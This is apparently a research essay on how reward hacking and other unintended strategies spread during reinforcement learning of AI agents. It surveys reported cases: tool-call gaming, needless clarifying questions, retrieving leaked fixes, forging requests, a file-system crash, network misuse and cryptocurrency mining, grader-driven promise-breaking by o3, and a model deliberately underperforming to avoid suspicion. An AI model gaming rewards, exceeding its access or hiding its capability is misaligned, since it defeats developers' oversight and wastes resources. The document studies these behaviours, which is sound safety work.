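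Hu and colleagues motivate InfoTree by claiming that independent attempts at hard problems mostly teach the model nothing, whatever the budget. That claim is too strong, because by their own formula nearly every group of 512 attempts contains both successes and failures, even at a success rate of 1%. Independent attempts do eventually find the rare success, though branching may find it with less compute. InfoTree also favors points with a high average reward, which could work against a rare strategy, because a path scores poorly on that term until one of its endings earns a reward.

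## Cases of unintended strategies found during training

Developers regularly find models earning reward in unintended ways, which researchers call *reward hacking*. If the number of episodes limits discovery, a strategy should spread after roughly the number of episodes its starting probability implies, regardless of their length. If length also matters, elaborate strategies should appear mainly in long agent tasks. Testing this requires knowing, for each case, how often the model used the strategy before training, how many episodes it had completed when the strategy spread, and how long those episodes were, but companies rarely publish any of these figures.

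### Cursor's cases

Cursor trains Composer partly on its users' real sessions. Each cycle collects billions of tokens, turns users' reactions into rewards and produces a new version of the model in about five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

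Cursor didn't train on the discarded examples, so they could not reinforce broken calls directly. But negative rewards made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, which shifted probability to other behaviours, presumably including broken calls. A very rare behaviour would gain almost nothing this way, so Composer probably made broken calls fairly often from the start, if only by accident.

Composer also asked needless clarifying questions for a similar reason. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. The share of sessions with edits began to fall, and Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

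The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how the model began to write long chains of thought in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal, which Cursor noticed while monitoring reinforcement learning. Cursor responds to such habits by adding rewards for better behaviour.

Each of the four behaviours needs only a single choice, and a coding model already asks questions, writes comments and uses the terminal, so training only had to make the behaviours more frequent. That probably took few episodes, but Cursor gives no starting rates or episode counts. For example, if a user session averages 20,000 tokens, a billion tokens contain 50,000 sessions, and a behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance per session would appear about five times.

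### Cases from long agent tasks

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained on real bugs from public software projects, for which the correct fix is often online. The developers removed later versions of the code stored with the project, which were the best-known leak. Later in training, agents found several new ways to retrieve the published fix, such as reconnecting their copy of the project to its online repository. The developers then blocked such tool calls, and when they read through episodes afterwards, they found that the hacking had effectively stopped.

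Retrieving a fix takes only a few steps and can begin at any turn. In the run with the block in place, the average episode grew from 50 turns to 130. If growth was steady, episodes in the second half were about 1.6 times as long as in the first, so at a fixed chance per turn, the strategy would have become only about 1.6 times as common per episode. If the run without the block lengthened similarly, longer episodes alone probably don't explain why so many new methods appeared late. The agent had also become more capable, and the developers had already closed the easiest route.

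*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the system that runs DeepSeek's training and test environments, reports that agents searched system logs for leftover answers and tried to forge requests from users. After DeepSeek restricted access, one agent tried to reach protected files through an unusual low-level operation, which corrupted the file system and forced a shutdown. This looks like a strategy built in steps, with an obstacle prompting the next one, but DeepSeek doesn't state whether such attempts earned reward or how many occurred in training rather than testing.

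Some unintended behaviour has no obvious connection to reward. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent model from Alibaba. During its reinforcement learning, agents probed internal networks, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used training chips to mine cryptocurrency, none of which their tasks required. The violations recurred in several runs with no clear pattern over time. If training had been reinforcing them, they should have become more common, so the model may simply have kept sampling these elaborate sequences of actions during ordinary training without learning to favour them.

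None of these sources gives the number of episodes that came before the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Source | When it appeared | Episode length | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tool calls | Jackson and colleagues | not given | not given | one choice at any turn |
| Needless questions | Jackson and colleagues | "at one point" | not given | one choice before an edit |
| Reasoning in comments | *Composer 2 Technical Report* | not given | not given for this case | one choice, often repeated |
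| Terminal only | *Composer 2 Technical Report* | not given | not given for this case | one choice, often repeated |
| Retrieving published fixes | *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | later stages | 50 to 130 turns, in the run with the block | a short sequence |
| Searching for leftover answers | *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* | not given | not given | from one step to a long sequence |
| Network misuse and mining | *Let It Flow* | intermittently | not given | a sequence |

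### Exploits with a known starting rate

Experiments with planted exploits fill some of these gaps. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. Each word had a separate 100-step run with a batch size of 128. The last column multiplies steps by batch size.

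| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 1,408 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 2,304 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 5,632 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 5,760 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | more than 12,800 |

At a rate of 0.16%, the first story with "Tuesday" should appear after about five steps on average, so most of the run went into reinforcing the word, not finding it. The percentages match counts out of 640 stories. If the sample was 640 stories, "Tuesday" appeared in only one of them, and its true rate is very uncertain.

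Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks take longer to emerge but still can, and that no level of rarity is safe. This goes beyond the evidence, because even the rarest word appeared about once in 640 stories. A one-in-a-million strategy would take about 7,800 steps of this size to appear once.

The difficulty of the visible task matters as well as the starting rate. When the model also had to meet several writing requirements, a hidden reward for "silver" took hold after 38 steps if the visible task was nearly impossible, but after 77 steps if the model could steadily improve at it.

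Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) reported similar findings in *SimHack*, based on 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million episodes, or about 59,000 per run. Two small models solved programming problems with flawed scoring, and in most runs a model could earn full reward by supplying its own tests. Deng and colleagues recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first step at which at least half the episodes contained a hack.

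A higher starting rate did not always lead to earlier onset. Four problem orders chosen with the help of a simulator delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. Training on easy problems first tended to make onset earlier, perhaps because correct solutions became scarce once only the hard problems remained.

Larger groups could also make hacking start earlier, which fits the idea that more attempts find rare hacks sooner. But Deng and colleagues measure onset in steps, and a step with 64 attempts per problem contains four times as many episodes as one with 16. Hacking that starts at an earlier step may therefore have taken more episodes to appear. The researchers also capped every answer at 1,536 tokens, so the runs don't test the effect of longer episodes.

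More training doesn't always increase reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended training runs on easy coding problems from 400 steps to 800. This doubled the number of episodes but barely changed the hacking rate.

EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*, but had more trouble than expected getting models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. Limited exploration seemed to be one cause, since Qwen models learned very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that the main cause was the models' failure to transfer hacks from one problem to another.

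Hacks did transfer in EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*. Researchers trained a different model on written examples of exploits and tested it on types the examples didn't cover. Early in training, about 10,000 attempts produced two exploits. Four generally more complicated types didn't appear until much later, but by the end the model used them in 44% of attempts. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the result weakens the assumption that a strategy can become common only after that strategy itself has succeeded once.

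### Hacking and task length

Two benchmarks relate hacking to the size of the task, though both test models after training. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far an agent's score on validation tests exceeds the real quality of its program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The average gap also grew with size. Much of the gap came from shortcuts for single features that failed when the features had to work together. A larger program has more places for such shortcuts, so they resemble a departure from the intended strategy that can happen at any point.

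*SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes longer exploit attempts on software tasks that take agents hours. Several needed 30 to 40 steps or more, but they used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but none of the attempts earned reward, so training would not have reinforced them.

These results suggest that long tasks allow elaborate strategies that short tasks don't. They can't show how quickly training would make such strategies common, because the models weren't trained on the outcomes.

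### Sensitivity to the grader during one o3 run

Reward hacking can also come from a general tendency to do whatever the grader, the process that assigns the score, seems to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

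Researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other said that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, on a task that gave it an incentive to break the promise.

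| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, while their preferences among those three changed comparatively little. However, the evidence was weak on the evaluation with ordinary agentic coding tasks, and most of the tests were short.

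Attention to the grader can help a little on many different tasks, so many small updates can build up a tendency like this, and it probably doesn't begin with one lucky episode. This fits the prediction by van der Weij and colleagues. In an earlier post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also found that models reasoned more about scoring and oversight as this kind of training went on.

The o3 results show that the tendency grew during training, but not whether more episodes or longer ones caused it. The late checkpoint had been trained on more episodes and tokens, with more updates, and its episodes may also have become longer. Højmark and colleagues give no figures for any of these, and their effects would be hard to separate in a single run anyway. When they compared test answers with similar amounts of reasoning, the late checkpoint still favoured the grader more. Longer test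 answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't control for the length of training episodes.

### Why elaborate strategies may be missing

Slower growth in the number of episodes does little to slow the spread of simple exploits. "Copper" took 5,760 episodes to spread, and R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million, about 900 times as many. Even a tenfold cut would leave more than enough episodes for a model to learn exploits that it already samples once in a few hundred attempts, although a larger model on harder tasks might learn them at a different speed.

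There are far fewer well-documented cases of elaborate strategies spreading through training. Models may never have sampled such strategies, as those who stress limited exploration would expect. The exploits in *SWE-Marathon* suggest that models may instead try elaborate strategies but seldom get them to work. Developers may also have failed to notice the ones that did work.

Published cases are a biased sample, because a behaviour is reported only if somebody notices it and the company chooses to describe it. Cursor noticed the needless questions because edits became less frequent. Alibaba learned of ROME's network activity from firewall alerts, not training curves, and one of DeepSeek's agents crashed a file system. A strategy that raises the score without side effects is harder to spot. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that cheats in simulated training gets a higher score,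 which looks like progress.

More capable models may also hide more of what they are doing. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as the amount of reinforcement learning increased, though they called this evidence anecdotal. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In one, a model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. In the other, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

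Failing to find a strategy is stronger evidence that it didn't occur when detection is better. If a perfect detector found no examples in 5.3 million episodes, the strategy's average rate would very probably be below about 1 in 1.8 million. If the detector caught only a tenth of examples, that upper limit would rise to about 1 in 180,000. Companies rarely publish how many episodes they searched or what share of hacks their monitors catch, so the lack of reported elaborate cases is only weak evidence that models haven't found any.
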